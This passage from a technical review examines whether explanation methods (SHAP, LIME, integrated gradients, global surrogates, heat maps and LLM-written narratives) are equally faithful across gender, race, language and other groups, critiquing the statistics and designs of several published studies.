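The zero follows from how SHAP works. Its scores and its base value always add up to the model's prediction, so a test that compares the sum with the prediction will find 100% fidelity for everybody. SHAP would pass this test even if it gave the credit to the wrong features. Suppose the base value is a 30% risk and the model predicts 70% for an applicant. The scores have to add up to 0.40, and both explanations in this table do:

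| Feature | Correct scores | Wrong scores |
|---|---|---|
| Length of loan | +0.25 | 0 |
| Checking account | +0.15 | +0.15 |
| Owns a telephone | 0 | +0.25 |
| Base value plus scores | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Prediction-gap fidelity can distinguish the correct scores from the wrong ones because it depends on which features rank highest, not on the sum of the scores. Suppose the researcher keeps the top two features and adds noise to the third. With the correct scores, the noise affects only the telephone feature and the prediction stays at 70%, but with the wrong scores, it affects the length of the loan and the prediction changes.

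Balagopalan and colleagues came close to the same result. When they limited SHAP to some of the features, the scores no longer had to add up to the prediction, and gaps between the groups appeared. LIME's gaps grew under the same restriction. This matters in practice because hardly anyone would read scores for all 49 features in the intensive-care data. A lender or hospital that shows people only the top few features should expect unequal fidelity from SHAP too.

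However, some of the inequality that Dai and colleagues attribute to SHAP probably comes from their measures. Ground-truth fidelity can count correct scores as errors for SHAP and integrated gradients, which both measure from a baseline. Plain gradients avoid this problem because the gradient of a logistic regression is its coefficients multiplied by a common factor. Both significant results for ground-truth fidelity were on German Credit, one for SHAP and one for integrated gradients, while plain gradients and SmoothGrad had p-values of 1.0.

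Similarly, SHAP and integrated gradients account for five of the six significant complexity gaps in logistic regressions. A person whose features are mostly near the baseline gets several scores close to zero, and therefore a shorter explanation. If such people are more common in one group, that group's explanations will be simpler on average without being less accurate.

This table separates the significant gaps on these two measures from those on prediction-gap fidelity, stability and consistency:

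| Method | All gaps | Ground-truth fidelity and complexity | Other three measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| SHAP | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Plain gradients | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| LIME | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| MAPLE | 1 | 0 | 1 |

On the other three measures, integrated gradients fall from first place to third and plain gradients move to first. The numbers are too small to conclude that one method is fairer than another. Despite its zero fidelity gap, SHAP still has four significant gaps in 18 comparisons, so it isn't perfectly equal across groups.

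### Text in which gender is also the answer

Dhaini and colleagues found far more disparities when they tested explanations of language models that classify text. They applied six attribution methods to five models, from TinyBERT (14 million parameters) to RoBERTa-large (355 million), and scored each explanation on seven measures of faithfulness, complexity and sensitivity. Sensitivity is the largest change in an explanation that a slight change to the input can cause. Of 5,040 combinations, 72.4% showed a significant difference between male and female texts, and 54.8% showed one with a Cohen's d of at least 0.2.

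Sample size explains part of the contrast with the 18.5% in Dai and colleagues. Dhaini and colleagues compared hundreds of individual texts per gender in each run, so they could detect smaller differences than the earlier study, which compared five averages with five others.

The choice of texts probably matters more. GECO, a public dataset of sentence pairs that differ only in gendered words such as "he" and "she" or "brother" and "sister", accounts for 2,940 of the 5,040 combinations. The model's task is to classify a sentence, or its subject, as male or female. Matching the pairs is a strength, because the male and female sentences can't differ in topic, length or difficulty. But all the female sentences belong to one class and all the male sentences to the other, so any difference in the explanations could be between genders or just between the two answers the model can give.

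Comprehensiveness, the drop in a model's confidence after deleting the important words, could differ between female and male sentences even if the explanation picked out the right word each time. For example, a classifier might learn to look for female words and answer "male" whenever it finds none. Deleting "she" from "She went home" would flip the prediction to "male", while deleting "he" from "He went home" would change nothing. Comprehensiveness would therefore be high for every female sentence and zero for every male one. A spam filter that looks for suspicious words and otherwise answers "not spam" would produce the same gap between spam and other messages, where it would not be a sign of discrimination.

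Dhaini and colleagues recognised that gender has an unusually strong influence in GECO, and they expected it to show the most disparity. To test whether the gaps came from biased text in the models' earlier training, they trained BERT and GPT-2 from random starting weights on GECO alone. More than 80% of the runs still had significant gaps, and the researchers conclude that the explanation methods contribute to the disparity. The experiment rules out the earlier training data as the only cause, but it keeps the two classes, and a network trained on perfectly balanced data can still default to one of them.

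The gaps in GECO appear to partly reflect such arbitrary choices. In several tests of GPT-2, all five runs had a significant gap, yet the average effect was close to zero and varied widely. The better-explained gender must therefore have changed from run to run, whereas a method biased against women would be expected to favour men each time. The researchers also note that, for a given model, explanations often scored as more faithful for the same gender, whichever method produced them. This suggests that the direction of the gap comes from the model rather than the method.

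Other gaps were more consistent. In both the pre-trained models and those trained from scratch, female sentences tended to score higher on soft comprehensiveness and male sentences on soft sufficiency. It is unclear which gender benefits, because the researchers' interpretation of soft sufficiency conflicts with their formula. They treat a low value as better, which would put female sentences ahead on both measures. But their appendix defines soft sufficiency as 1 minus the drop in the model's output, so a high value should be better, and each gender would be ahead on one measure. English could also contribute to these gaps, because "her" corresponds to both "him" and "his", which gives a classifier fewer distinct female words to learn than male ones.

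Repeating the experiment with classes unrelated to people, such as sentences in the past and present tense, would be a good way to settle the question. If the gaps between those classes were just as large, the gaps between genders would be weak evidence of a gender effect.

### Text in which gender is only one influence

The study's other two datasets are more informative about people. For one, Dhaini and colleagues had the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 1,675 pairs of sentences, such as "As a woman CFO, she cut budgets ruthlessly" and the same sentence about a man. The task was to decide whether each sentence stereotyped that gender. For the other, they turned the COMPAS records of 1,175 women and 4,997 men into short texts listing prior offences, age, race and sex, from which the models predicted who would reoffend.

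According to the counts in the researchers' tables, about 83% of the runs on GECO had a significant gap, compared with 48% on the stereotype sentences and 55% on COMPAS. These counts add up to slightly less than the published total. The much lower rates outside GECO support the idea that the overlap between gender and label inflated the overall figure. COMPAS, where gender has the least influence, had a slightly higher rate than the stereotype sentences, which doesn't fit the steady decline the researchers describe as that influence weakens.

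Even 48% is almost ten times what chance would produce, so the study gives fairly strong evidence that measured explanation quality often differs between male and female texts, even when gender isn't the label. The COMPAS result is probably the most relevant to real decisions, but it has a weaker version of the same problem. If a model predicts reoffending more often for men, comparing men with women partly means comparing different predictions. Comparing only men and women who received the same prediction would help, but the researchers pooled everyone in each group.

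The choice of measure also had a large effect. On COMPAS, 63% of the runs had significant gaps in ordinary comprehensiveness and sufficiency, but fewer than 40% had gaps in the soft versions, which blank out words only partially. On GECO, gaps were more common in the soft versions, appearing in more than 95% of runs. Two auditors using different kinds of measure could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether the problem was widespread.

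RoBERTa-large had the fewest disparities on COMPAS, but it seems to have predicted the same outcome for every defendant, since it identified none of the cases in one class and all of those in the other. An explanation of a model that ignores its input has almost nothing to describe, so the low count doesn't support Dhaini and colleagues' suggestion that larger models may have fewer disparities. Without RoBERTa, the share of significant gaps on COMPAS rises from 55% to 61%.

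FairBERTa, a version of BERT trained on texts with altered gender words, had significant gaps in 48% of its COMPAS runs, compared with 68% for ordinary BERT. The difference is encouraging and worth following up, but it comes from one pair of models on one dataset.

The explanation methods also ranked differently on text than on tabular data. On tabular data, Dai and colleagues found the most disparities with integrated gradients and comparatively few with LIME. In the text study, integrated gradients had the lowest share of combinations showing a significant gap with a considerable effect, at 49%, compared with 57% for LIME and 59% for SHAP. SHAP was near the top in both studies. The six methods in the text study ranged only from 49% to 60%, so choosing a different method is unlikely to solve the problem by itself, and an organisation would need to test the methods on its own model and data.

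### Differences between languages

Some people may get worse explanations because of the language they write in. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods in Natural Language Inference* (2022) tests this with models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. If a model treats an English sentence and its Swahili translation alike, matching words should get similar attribution scores. The more closely the scores correlate across languages, the more faithful the attributions are assumed to be.

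Attributions were less faithful by this measure in Thai, Swahili and Urdu, the three languages in which the models performed worst. Faithfulness varied little among the other languages. Across languages, faithfulness and model accuracy had a correlation of 0.83. The reported p-value of 0.02 implies that this correlation is based on only about seven languages, so its exact size is uncertain.

If the pattern holds, a person who writes in Swahili is more likely to get a wrong answer and also less likely to get an explanation that would reveal the mistake. But the explanations may not be worse. A model that understands Swahili poorly may rely on different words than it does in English. An accurate explanation would then score those words differently, and the measure would count the difference as unfaithfulness. As in GECO, it is hard to separate the quality of the explanation from the behaviour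 of the model.

*Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* (Zhao and Aletras, 2024) avoided part of this problem by comparing models within the same language. The study covered five languages and five attribution methods. Attributions differed in faithfulness between multilingual models and models built for a single language, and the larger the multilingual model, the less faithful its attributions were compared with those of the single-language model. Zhao and Aletras suspect that the difference comes from the tokenizers, which split text into the pieces that a model reads.

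This result matters most for speakers of languages that have no good model of their own, since they depend on multilingual ones. It also suggests that explanations won't necessarily improve as models grow. Both studies compare whole languages, so they don't test whether explanations are also less faithful for people who write in a dialect or a second language. An employer or public authority that works in a single language would need that comparison.

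### Medical images

For images, an attribution is a heat map that highlights the regions with the most influence on the prediction. In *Beyond Predictive Fairness*, Djoumessi and Berens (2026) trained a neural network to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, on a collection of 90,595 retinal photographs. They found that the heat maps were similar across five ethnic groups, which the dataset labels Latin American, African descent, Indian origin, Caucasian and Asian.

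The network itself was clearly unequal. It detected 77% of the cases among patients of Indian origin but only 54% among Caucasian patients. To find out whether it looked at different parts of the eye, the researchers scaled each heat map so that its values added up to 1, averaged the maps within each group, and computed

consistency = 1 − JS(μ₁, μ₂)

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the average maps of two groups and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical maps and 1 for maps that don't overlap at all. Each group's average consistency with the other four was between 0.89 and 0.92 with one heat-map method and between 0.85 and 0.88 with another. So the large difference in detection did not come with a comparable difference in the maps.

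This result is useful evidence against the idea that explanations must differ wherever accuracy does. But it is a weak test of explanation quality, because two groups can have similar maps that are equally wrong. The researchers also used only correctly classified images. A doctor most needs a good explanation when the network has missed the disease, and this choice excluded those cases, including almost half of the Caucasian patients who had the disease.

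Averaging may also hide differences. Individual heat maps had a consistency of only 0.53 to 0.57 with the average map of their own group, so patients within a group varied far more than the group averages did. All the photographs show a round retina in the same position, so averaging several hundred maps will probably produce a similar blur for any group. The maps were also coarse, at 16 by 16 squares, while early signs of the disease can be tiny. Djoumessi and Berens acknowledge these limits. Without knowing how consistent two random halves of the same group are, it is hard to tell whether 0.90 is high.

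The same baseline would help interpret the result for the one group that stood out. Among patients with the mildest form of the disease, consistency was lowest for Asian patients, at 0.79, and highest for Latin American patients, at 0.87. Small samples could explain this. The full dataset has 321 images of mild disease from Asian patients and 5,787 from Latin American patients, and the test set contained about 15% of each. The test set therefore had fewer than 50 such images from Asian patients, even before removing the ones the network got wrong. An average over so few maps is noisier, which is enough to make it less similar to the others.

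A stronger test would be to cover the highlighted region in each photograph and measure how much the prediction changes, separately for each group and for detected and missed cases. This would show whether the heat maps identify what the network used, and whether they do so equally well for every group.

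## Why explanations fit some groups worse than others

A surrogate can fit one group perfectly and another not at all, even when the software makes no mistake. Suppose a lender's model approves everyone whose score is above zero, and the surrogate is a single straight line with one feature, x. The score equals x in group A and −x in group B. In both groups, x is centred on zero and has the same spread. The model can only behave like this if its inputs include the applicant's group or other features that reveal it.

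The line that best fits everybody has the slope

slope = (share of A) × 1 + (share of B) × (−1)

When 90% of people are in group A and 10% are in group B, the surrogate's line has a slope of 0.8. Because the slope is positive, the surrogate makes the same decision as the model for everyone in group A and the opposite decision for everyone in group B. Its fidelity is 100% for A, 0% for B and 90% overall.

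This table shows the surrogate's average squared error for different shares, when x has a standard deviation of 1.

| Share of A | Slope | Error for A | Error for B | Error for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.8 | 0.04 | 3.24 | 0.36 |
| 70% | 0.4 | 0.36 | 1.96 | 0.84 |
| 50% | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Balancing the groups makes the surrogate's slope zero. This closes the gap, but only because the surrogate gives everyone the same score, which makes it useless to both groups.

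One group gets bad explanations because the surrogate uses a single slope to describe two opposite patterns. Group B's share of the data determines only which group that is. Even at 49% of the population, B would have a fidelity of zero. The total number of applicants doesn't matter, since a hundred and a million produce the same slope if the shares are the same. A surrogate with a separate slope for each group would be exact for both, however small B was.

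### Local explanations where data are thin

LIME fits a new line for each person, which should help, but its neighbourhoods can be wide. In their tests, Balagopalan and colleagues rescaled each continuous feature to a standard deviation of 1. By default, LIME then makes copies of the person by adding noise with the same standard deviation. On each of these features, a typical copy is therefore about as far from the person as a typical member of the population is from the average.

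LIME varies its copies of an applicant by the standard deviation of the whole population, which is large for a group whose members resemble one another. Suppose a majority of 90% has an average income of $52,000 with a standard deviation of $10,000, and a minority has an average of $32,000 with a standard deviation of $3,000. The standard deviation for the whole population is about $11,300. For a typical majority applicant, 92% of the copies have an income within two of the majority's standard deviations of its average. For a typical minority applicant, only 40% of the copies are within two of the minority's standard deviations of its average. Most of the minority applicant's copies therefore have incomes that are rare in the minority, and the explanation may partly describe how the model treats other people. LIME gives distant copies less weight, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove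 it.

The model's predictions for such copies may also be arbitrary. Training shapes a neural network's predictions only where there are examples, so two networks with the same accuracy can disagree about cases unlike any in the data. If a group has few members in the training data, many copies of its members will be cases of this kind. A linear formula may match the network's predictions for them poorly, and even a formula that matched them well would describe behaviour with no basis in the data.

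Curved decision boundaries make explanations less accurate even when data are plentiful. Suppose a model adds ten points of risk for each year of a loan beyond the third, and nothing for shorter loans. LIME makes copies of an application with loan lengths that vary by a standard deviation of one year. For simplicity, assume all copies count equally. For an applicant who wants a six-year loan, nearly all the copies are longer than three years, and LIME's formula correctly gives ten points a year. For a three-year loan, only half the copies are longer than three years. The best-fitting line then rises by five points a year and puts the applicant's own risk four points too high. If one group mostly wants loans of about three years, its members will get worse explanations than people who want six-year loans, however many of its members are in the data.

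### Four causes in simulated data

Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, separated some of these causes by generating 20,000 artificial people and changing one thing at a time. Half the people belong to a group they call disadvantaged. Everyone has two features, C and L. C follows the same bell curve in both groups, while L rises with C and is 0.7 higher on average in the advantaged group. In the basic version, both groups follow the same rule:

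i = 0.5C − 1.5L + 0.5

People with a high value of i have a 90% chance of a positive outcome, and people with a low value have a 10% chance. The researchers trained logistic regressions and neural networks on 70% of the data, with and without the protected attribute as an input. They used LIME to explain the predictions for the other 30% and compared the fidelity of its explanations between the groups.

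| Cause | What the researchers changed | Largest reported gap for neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Sample size | The disadvantaged group's share of the training data, from 50% down to 5% | 1.6 points |
| Covariate shift | They removed disadvantaged people with low L from the training data, leaving as little as 20% of the range | 4.5 points |
| Concept shift | The effect of L on the outcome in the disadvantaged group | 27.6 points |
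| Omitted variable | They hid C from the model and varied its effect on the outcome | 1.6 points |

Sample size had almost no effect on models without the protected attribute. Their gap was about 0.2 points whether the disadvantaged group made up 5% or 50% of the training data. With 3,000 test cases per group and a fidelity of about 99%, chance alone would produce a gap of that size. The 1.6-point gap came from a model that had the protected attribute, with the disadvantaged group making up 5% of the training data. It is unclear which kind of model this was, because the paper's summary gives the figure for neural networks but its detailed results give it for logistic regression.

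The protected attribute also made covariate shift more harmful. With only 20% of the range left, the gap was 4.5 points for a neural network with the attribute and 0.8 for one without it. With the full range, it was 0.2 for both. This is probably because low values of L lead to positive outcomes, so removing people with low L leaves a disadvantaged group with almost only negative outcomes. A network can then learn a false link between the group and the outcome, which fails for the people missing from the training data.

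Hiding C produced a gap of 1.55 points for a neural network when C had its strongest effect on the outcome, compared with 0.09 when the network had C as an input. For logistic regression, hiding C made practically no difference.

### The 27.6-point gap

Concept shift means that the same feature values predict different outcomes in different groups. Mhasawade and colleagues created it by keeping the slope on L at +0.5 for the advantaged group and changing the slope for the other group. Their "low" setting has a slope of +0.5 for both groups, so it contains no concept shift. The table gives the gaps for the other two settings, in percentage points.

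| Model | Moderate (slope −0.5) | High (slope −1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network without the protected attribute | 3.70 | 27.63 |
| Neural network with it | 1.47 | 5.92 |
| Logistic regression without it | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Logistic regression with it | 0.17 | 0.55 |

The moderate setting already has equal and opposite slopes, like the example at the start of this section, but its largest gap is only 3.7 points, so opposite slopes alone can't explain the jump to 27.6. LIME does better than the single line because it fits each person separately.

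Part of the jump probably occurs because the disadvantaged group is close to the cut-off in the high setting. People with a high C also tend to have a high L, and for this group the two effects almost cancel. If the noise in L has a standard deviation of 0.1, which is the natural reading of the paper's formula, their values of i average −0.2 with a standard deviation of only 0.16, while the advantaged group's have a standard deviation of 0.65. The cut-off is at zero, so a small error in LIME's formula can reverse the decision for many disadvantaged people. Another simulation with equally strong concept shift could produce a much smaller gap.

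Leaving out the protected attribute made the gap almost five times as large. The network still treated the groups differently because the other two features reveal the group. Subtracting 0.3C from L leaves a value near 0.7 for advantaged people and near 0 for disadvantaged people. A network without the attribute therefore has to switch from one rule to the other somewhere between those values. LIME's copies fall on both sides of the switch, so a straight line can't fit the network's outputs for them. When the attribute is an input, LIME can give it its own coefficient, which probably explains the smaller gap.

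The logistic regressions had almost no gap in fidelity because LIME can imitate a linear model nearly perfectly. But a logistic regression with these inputs can't represent opposite slopes either, so the error appears in its predictions instead. The accuracy gap between the groups grew with concept shift for all the models, including the linear ones. An auditor who looked only at fidelity would prefer the logistic regression, even though it missed the pattern in one of the groups.

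### The same causes in census data

Mhasawade and colleagues repeated the experiments on the Adult dataset. They treated men as the disadvantaged group because the models predicted men's incomes less accurately: one neural network was right for 78% of men and 92% of women. According to the abstract, the findings on concept shift and omitted variables are consistent with the simulations. The tables suggest otherwise. In the simulations, leaving out sex or another relevant feature widened the largest gaps, but on Adult it narrowed all four gaps between men and women:

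| Feature left out | Neural network with it | Neural network without it | Logistic regression with it | Logistic regression without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 7.8 | 6.7 | 6.3 | 4.6 |
| Nationality | 8.3 | 7.0 | 1.7 | 1.3 |

The Adult dataset also can't show how much concept shift matters, because nobody can vary it in real data. The researchers did find that working hours predict income differently for men and women, but they used a threshold of p ≤ 0.1, which even a tiny difference would meet with almost 49,000 people.

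The other two experiments had mixed results. The paper calls the figures gaps between groups, but they appear to be gaps from the average, which on Adult are about a third as large as the gaps between groups. When the share of men in the training data rose from 5% to 50%, the gap for logistic regression fell from 3.8 to 1.4 points without sex as an input, and from 2.1 to 1.1 with it. The gaps for the neural networks changed by less than a point. So group size mattered on real data, but mainly for the simpler model.

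Mhasawade and colleagues created covariate shift by removing men who worked long hours from the training data. As coverage rose from 20% to 100%, the gap for the neural network without sex as an input fell from 4.6 to 2.9 points, consistent with the simulations. For the network with sex as an input, the gap rose from 0.5 to 2.9 points. They suggest that the results differ from the simulations because sex has a real effect on income in the Adult dataset and the relationships in it aren't linear. This explanation is plausible, but one dataset can't confirm it.

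### Whether scarce data are the main cause

In the simulations, a group that made up 5% of the training data got explanations as faithful as everyone else's, as long as it followed the same rule and the model didn't have the protected attribute as an input. This result counts against the simple version of an idea many researchers start from, that groups get worse explanations because the data includes too few of their members. Popoola and Sheppard describe a causal chain that begins with imbalanced data and ends with unequal chances of changing a decision. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that rare groups may be harder to approximate and will naturally have lower fidelity.

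However, this was an easy test. If the training set kept its full size, 5% of it was still 700 people, which is plenty for learning a rule with two features. By contrast, the intensive-care data have 49 features, and some intersectional groups in Adult have fewer than 50 members. Both groups in the simulation also followed the same rule, so a model could learn the small group's rule from the large group's data. The simulation shows that a small share isn't enough on its own to cause a gap, but it doesn't rule out that having little data causes one when the groups differ.

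Covariate shift is a kind of scarcity in which particular people are missing, since the experiment removed them from the training data. Adding more members of the group wouldn't help much if they all resembled those already there. This suggests that a lender should check whether the training data has enough cases similar to the people it needs to explain decisions to, because a count of the group can't show that.

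The results on real data are also evidence against scarcity as the main cause. In the earlier comparisons of two groups, the larger group had the worse explanations half the time. Balagopalan and colleagues also retrained the black-box models after duplicating records at random until all groups were the same size. LIME's gap for the neural network on Adult fell only from 20.6 to 19.1 points. On the law-school data, LIME's gap in agreement fell from 12.2 to 6.7 points, but its AUROC gap rose from 6.6 to 8.6, and the decision tree's AUROC gap rose from 5.8 to 10.8. Duplicates give a group more weight without adding information, so the retraining results are evidence about imbalance, and testing scarcity would require data on new people.

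Scarce data probably make explanations worse mainly when combined with something else, such as a different pattern in the smaller group or a lack of certain kinds of people. The simulations alone can't rank the causes, because the size of each gap depends on how strongly the researchers applied each change, and there is no common scale for comparing a drop to a 5% share with a reversed slope.

### Group information in the features

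A fidelity gap also requires the groups to differ in the features that the model and the surrogate use, because whether the two agree about a person depends only on that person's features. If both groups had the same mix of feature values, and neither the model nor the surrogate had the protected attribute as an input, average fidelity would be the same for both groups, even with a terrible surrogate. The example with opposite slopes meets this requirement because the model uses the group, or something that reveals it, in addition to x, which has the same distribution in both groups.

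Balagopalan and colleagues make a version of this argument for people with a positive true outcome. They also found that, in all four datasets, a classifier could identify the minority group from the other features clearly better than chance. Leaving the protected attribute out of the model, as they did throughout, therefore didn't remove information about group membership.

Next they tried to remove it by keeping only features that individually carry no information about the group. On the law-school data, so little was left that every model predicted the same outcome for all students, and the gap was zero only because there was nothing to explain. On the intensive-care data they kept ten features, from which a classifier could predict a patient's sex barely better than chance (an AUROC of 0.54, where 0.5 is chance). The black-box models still predicted deaths with an AUROC above 0.7.

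With these ten features, the gaps in agreement for global surrogates fell to at most 0.6 points, from between 0.9 and 2.2 with all the features. The gap in AUROC for decision trees still reached 6.6 points, compared with 3.0 and 8.1 before. The smaller gaps in agreement are consistent with the mathematical argument, but the experiment adds little support for it because the models predicted too few deaths for either measure to be reliable.

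Checking features one at a time can also miss combinations that identify a person's group. In the simulation by Mhasawade and colleagues, group membership can't be predicted from C alone but can be predicted almost perfectly from C and L together. A company could therefore remove every feature that looks suspicious on its own and still have a model that treats the groups differently.

### Models trained to be fairer

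Balagopalan and colleagues noticed that the largest fidelity gaps occurred on the Adult and law-school datasets, where the black-box models were also the least fair. This pattern depends on how one measures fairness. A common measure, the demographic parity gap, is the difference between two groups in the share of favourable predictions. By this measure, the reoffending models were less fair than the Adult models, with a gap of 22 points compared with 16 to 18, but their fidelity gaps were at most 2.4 points.

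To test the connection, the researchers trained new neural networks together with an adversary, a second model that is trained to predict a person's group from the first model's predictions and the true outcome. The first model learns to predict outcomes while making the adversary fail. This reduced the demographic parity gap from 14 to 9 points on the law-school data and from 2 to 0.6 points on the intensive-care data. The table shows the fidelity gaps in percentage points before and after.

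| Dataset | Global surrogate | Gap in agreement | Gap in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law school | Additive model | 7.3 → 1.5 | 5.2 → 1.4 |
| Law school | Decision tree | 7.4 → 0.8 | 5.8 → 7.0 |
| Intensive care | Additive model | 2.2 → 1.0 | 1.8 → 0.6 |
| Intensive care | Decision tree | 2.0 → 1.6 | 3.0 → 4.1 |

All the gaps in agreement shrank, but the decision trees' gaps in AUROC grew. The additive model's improvement on the law-school data is the most convincing because it appears in both measures. The intensive-care results are less informative because that model was almost fair to begin with.

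A fairer model may also be easier to imitate simply because its predictions barely vary. When the researchers reduced the demographic parity gap on the law-school data to about one point, the model predicted that over 99% of students would pass the bar. A surrogate that predicted a pass for everyone would then agree with it almost perfectly for every group.

A fair model does not guarantee equally good explanations either. In the example with opposite slopes, the model approves half of each group if x is symmetric around zero, so the demographic parity gap is zero, but the fidelity gap is 100 points. Equal approval rates do not show whether the model uses the features in the same way for both groups.

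### Explanations with fewer features

The gap also depends on the explanation method's settings, such as the number of features an explanation may use. In tests by Balagopalan and colleagues, a tighter limit widened the gaps for LIME and SHAP. It had no steady effect on the gaps for global surrogates, although a decision tree with only 15 features could have a larger gap than one with more.

A shorter explanation can favour one group. Suppose a model scores group A only by income and group B only by savings, and A makes up 60% of the population. Both features have a standard deviation of 1 and are unrelated to each other in both groups. A linear surrogate fitted to the whole population gives income a coefficient of 0.6 and savings 0.4. If the surrogate can use only one feature, it keeps income, which explains more of the scores overall. The table shows how closely the surrogate's scores correlate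 with the model's.

| Features in the surrogate | Correlation for A | Correlation for B |
|---|---|---|
| Income and savings | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| Income only | 1 | 0 |

Dropping savings makes the explanation perfect for ranking the people in A and worthless for B. Members of B would read that the decision depended on their income, which the model ignored for them. LIME is less vulnerable to this mistake than a global surrogate because it can choose different features for each person. It still makes the mistake if the model treats too many of LIME's altered copies of people in B like people in A.

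The gaps also depend on the size of LIME's random changes. Balagopalan and colleagues varied the standard deviation of the noise from 0.001 to 20 and found gaps over much of that range, but only small ones at both extremes. The gaps were small there because they measured fidelity only for the original person, not for the randomly changed copies. When the noise is tiny, the copies are nearly identical to the person, so the formula has little more than one prediction to reproduce. When the noise is huge, most copies are so far from the person that they get almost no weight, and the formula again matches the prediction for the person almost perfectly.

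A low gap when the noise is tiny or huge doesn't mean the explanations are good. With tiny noise, the formula describes only changes too small to matter to an applicant, and with huge noise it provides little usable information about nearby cases. A fairer test would compare the formula with the model on realistic changes to each person's record, such as a loan that is six months shorter, and compute the gap from those comparisons.

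## Explanations written by language models

A narrative explanation can be wrong even when the attribution scores behind it are perfect, because a language model can make mistakes when turning them into prose. In the pipeline that Van den Bulck and colleagues tested, a random forest predicts an applicant's risk and SHAP scores the features. A program then fills in a prompt with the three highest-scoring features, the applicant's whole profile, the typical values among accepted applicants, the predicted risk and the cut-off. A language model uses this prompt to write an explanation of up to 250 words addressed to the applicant.

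The language model could get the facts right by copying them from the prompt, but its explanations also reflect assumptions about what makes a good borrower or employee. In the German Credit dataset, for example, a credit history labelled "critical" can lower the predicted risk, but OpenAI's small model gpt-4o-mini presented it as a drawback every time. The researchers call such errors plausible falsehoods. In 86% of the errors about whether a feature helped or hurt the applicant, the explanation presented something that had helped as a reason for the refusal.

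Applicants have little chance of noticing these errors, because the prompt forbids the language model to quote the SHAP scores. The prompt also asks for advice on what to do next, which SHAP can't supply because its scores divide the current prediction among the input features and don't show what the forest would predict for a different application. The researchers didn't test whether following the advice would change the decision.

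### Three versions of every narrative

Van den Bulck and colleagues used German Credit, the law-school data, a survey of 1,174 private-sector employees in Saudi Arabia and the records of 649 Portuguese secondary-school students. They attached an unfavourable decision to each prediction: a refused loan for bad credit risks, rejection from law school for people predicted to fail the bar exam, a denied promotion for employees likely to leave, and compulsory remedial classes for students likely to fail. They then picked 100 people from each dataset who would have received the unfavourable decision.

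None of the forests had access to protected attributes. The researchers varied only what the language model could see. One version of the prompt disclosed the person's true attributes, another withheld them, and a third changed one attribute, for instance from female to male, and left the rest of the profile alone. This allows five comparisons:

| Narratives compared | What a difference would show |
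|---|---|
| Two groups, attributes disclosed | The groups get different narratives |
| Two groups, attributes withheld | Differences in the groups' feature values are enough to cause this |
| The same people, attributes disclosed and withheld | Disclosing the attributes changes the narrative |
| The same people, true and swapped attribute | The value of the attribute changes the narrative |
| Women relabelled as men, and actual men | Feature values matter even when the label is the same |

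Another language model, Grok 4.20, extracted the claims from each narrative so that the researchers could compare them with the prompt. The researchers checked 100 narratives by hand, found no extraction errors in 94, and rechecked every significant result. The table shows how often each model stated a feature's value, direction and rank correctly when given the attributes, and how many significant differences in faithfulness the five comparisons found.

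| Model | Value | Direction | Rank | Significant differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% | 0 |
| gpt-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% | 0 |
| mistral-large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% | 3 |
| ministral-14b | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% | 5 |
| gpt-4o-mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% | 11 |

Some of these differences are probably due to chance. The researchers corrected for multiple testing separately within each small batch of tests, such as those for one dataset, one language model and one protected attribute. There were more than 800 batches, and each had up to a 5% chance of producing a false finding if no real differences existed. Chance alone could therefore produce false findings in about 40 batches, and the whole study reports 59 significant differences, including those in content and tone. The real number of false findings is probably well below 40, because many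 tests had too little variation to reach significance. Still, a result is much more convincing when its cause is also visible in the narratives.

### The Saudi employees

The clearest case of this kind is gpt-4o-mini's treatment of work experience. In the scores given in the prompt, having one to five years of experience counted in favour of every Saudi employee who had it. But gpt-4o-mini described it as a disadvantage in 37 of 39 cases, on the grounds that longer experience "correlates with stability and commitment", which is a reasonable guess about employees in general.

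The error affected women more because 53% of them had one to five years of experience, compared with 26% of men. gpt-4o-mini got the direction of the most important feature right for 37% of women and 70% of men. If experience was the top feature for everyone in this range, reversing its direction 95% of the time would by itself account for about 26 of the 33 points observed (0.95 × 27). A woman who read such a narrative would think she was denied the promotion because of her short career, when it had improved her chances.

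gpt-4o-mini made the same mistake more often for younger employees, of whom 69% were in this range, compared with 16% of those over 30. It got the top feature's direction right for 34% of the younger group and 67% of the older one. When the researchers relabelled the younger employees as older, the figure hardly changed, at 32%. This is good evidence that the model was reacting to the years of experience and not to the person's age.

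The evidence is weaker on whether the gap between women and men persists when the model can't see anyone's sex. Van den Bulck and colleagues conclude that withholding attributes doesn't remove differences in faithfulness, but with the attributes withheld, they list significant results only for German Credit and the student data. The gap in the Saudi data may have shrunk, or it may just have missed the threshold for significance.

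### Refusals with nothing to blame

The language models also invented reasons when none of the top features counted against the person, which was the case for a third of the Portuguese students. Both Mistral models sometimes presented strengths as risks in these cases. The explanation for one student who had never failed a class read, "your record shows you've faced challenges in the past". These cases were more common among students in poor health (44%) than among the others (25%). With the attributes withheld, mistral-large stated the direction of features correctly 83% of the time for students in poor health and 92% for the rest.

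The low cut-off probably explains why so many students had only favourable features. Suppose SHAP's base value is 30% and a student's features lower the risk to 15%. With the researchers' 10% cut-off, the student still has to take remedial classes. An accurate narrative would be that the student's record was better than average but the threshold was very strict. The researchers lowered their cut-offs to get enough unfavourable decisions, so this error may be rarer in organisations that refuse only people with above-average risk.

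### Disclaimers in the law-school narratives

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the most accurate directions, but it produced half of the 34 significant differences in what the narratives covered. In the law-school data, it often added a sentence assuring applicants that their gender and race had not affected the decision. When race was disclosed, this sentence appeared in 38% of narratives for non-white applicants and 12% of those for white applicants. When the researchers relabelled the non-white applicants as white, the share fell from 38% to 10%, so the race label caused the difference.

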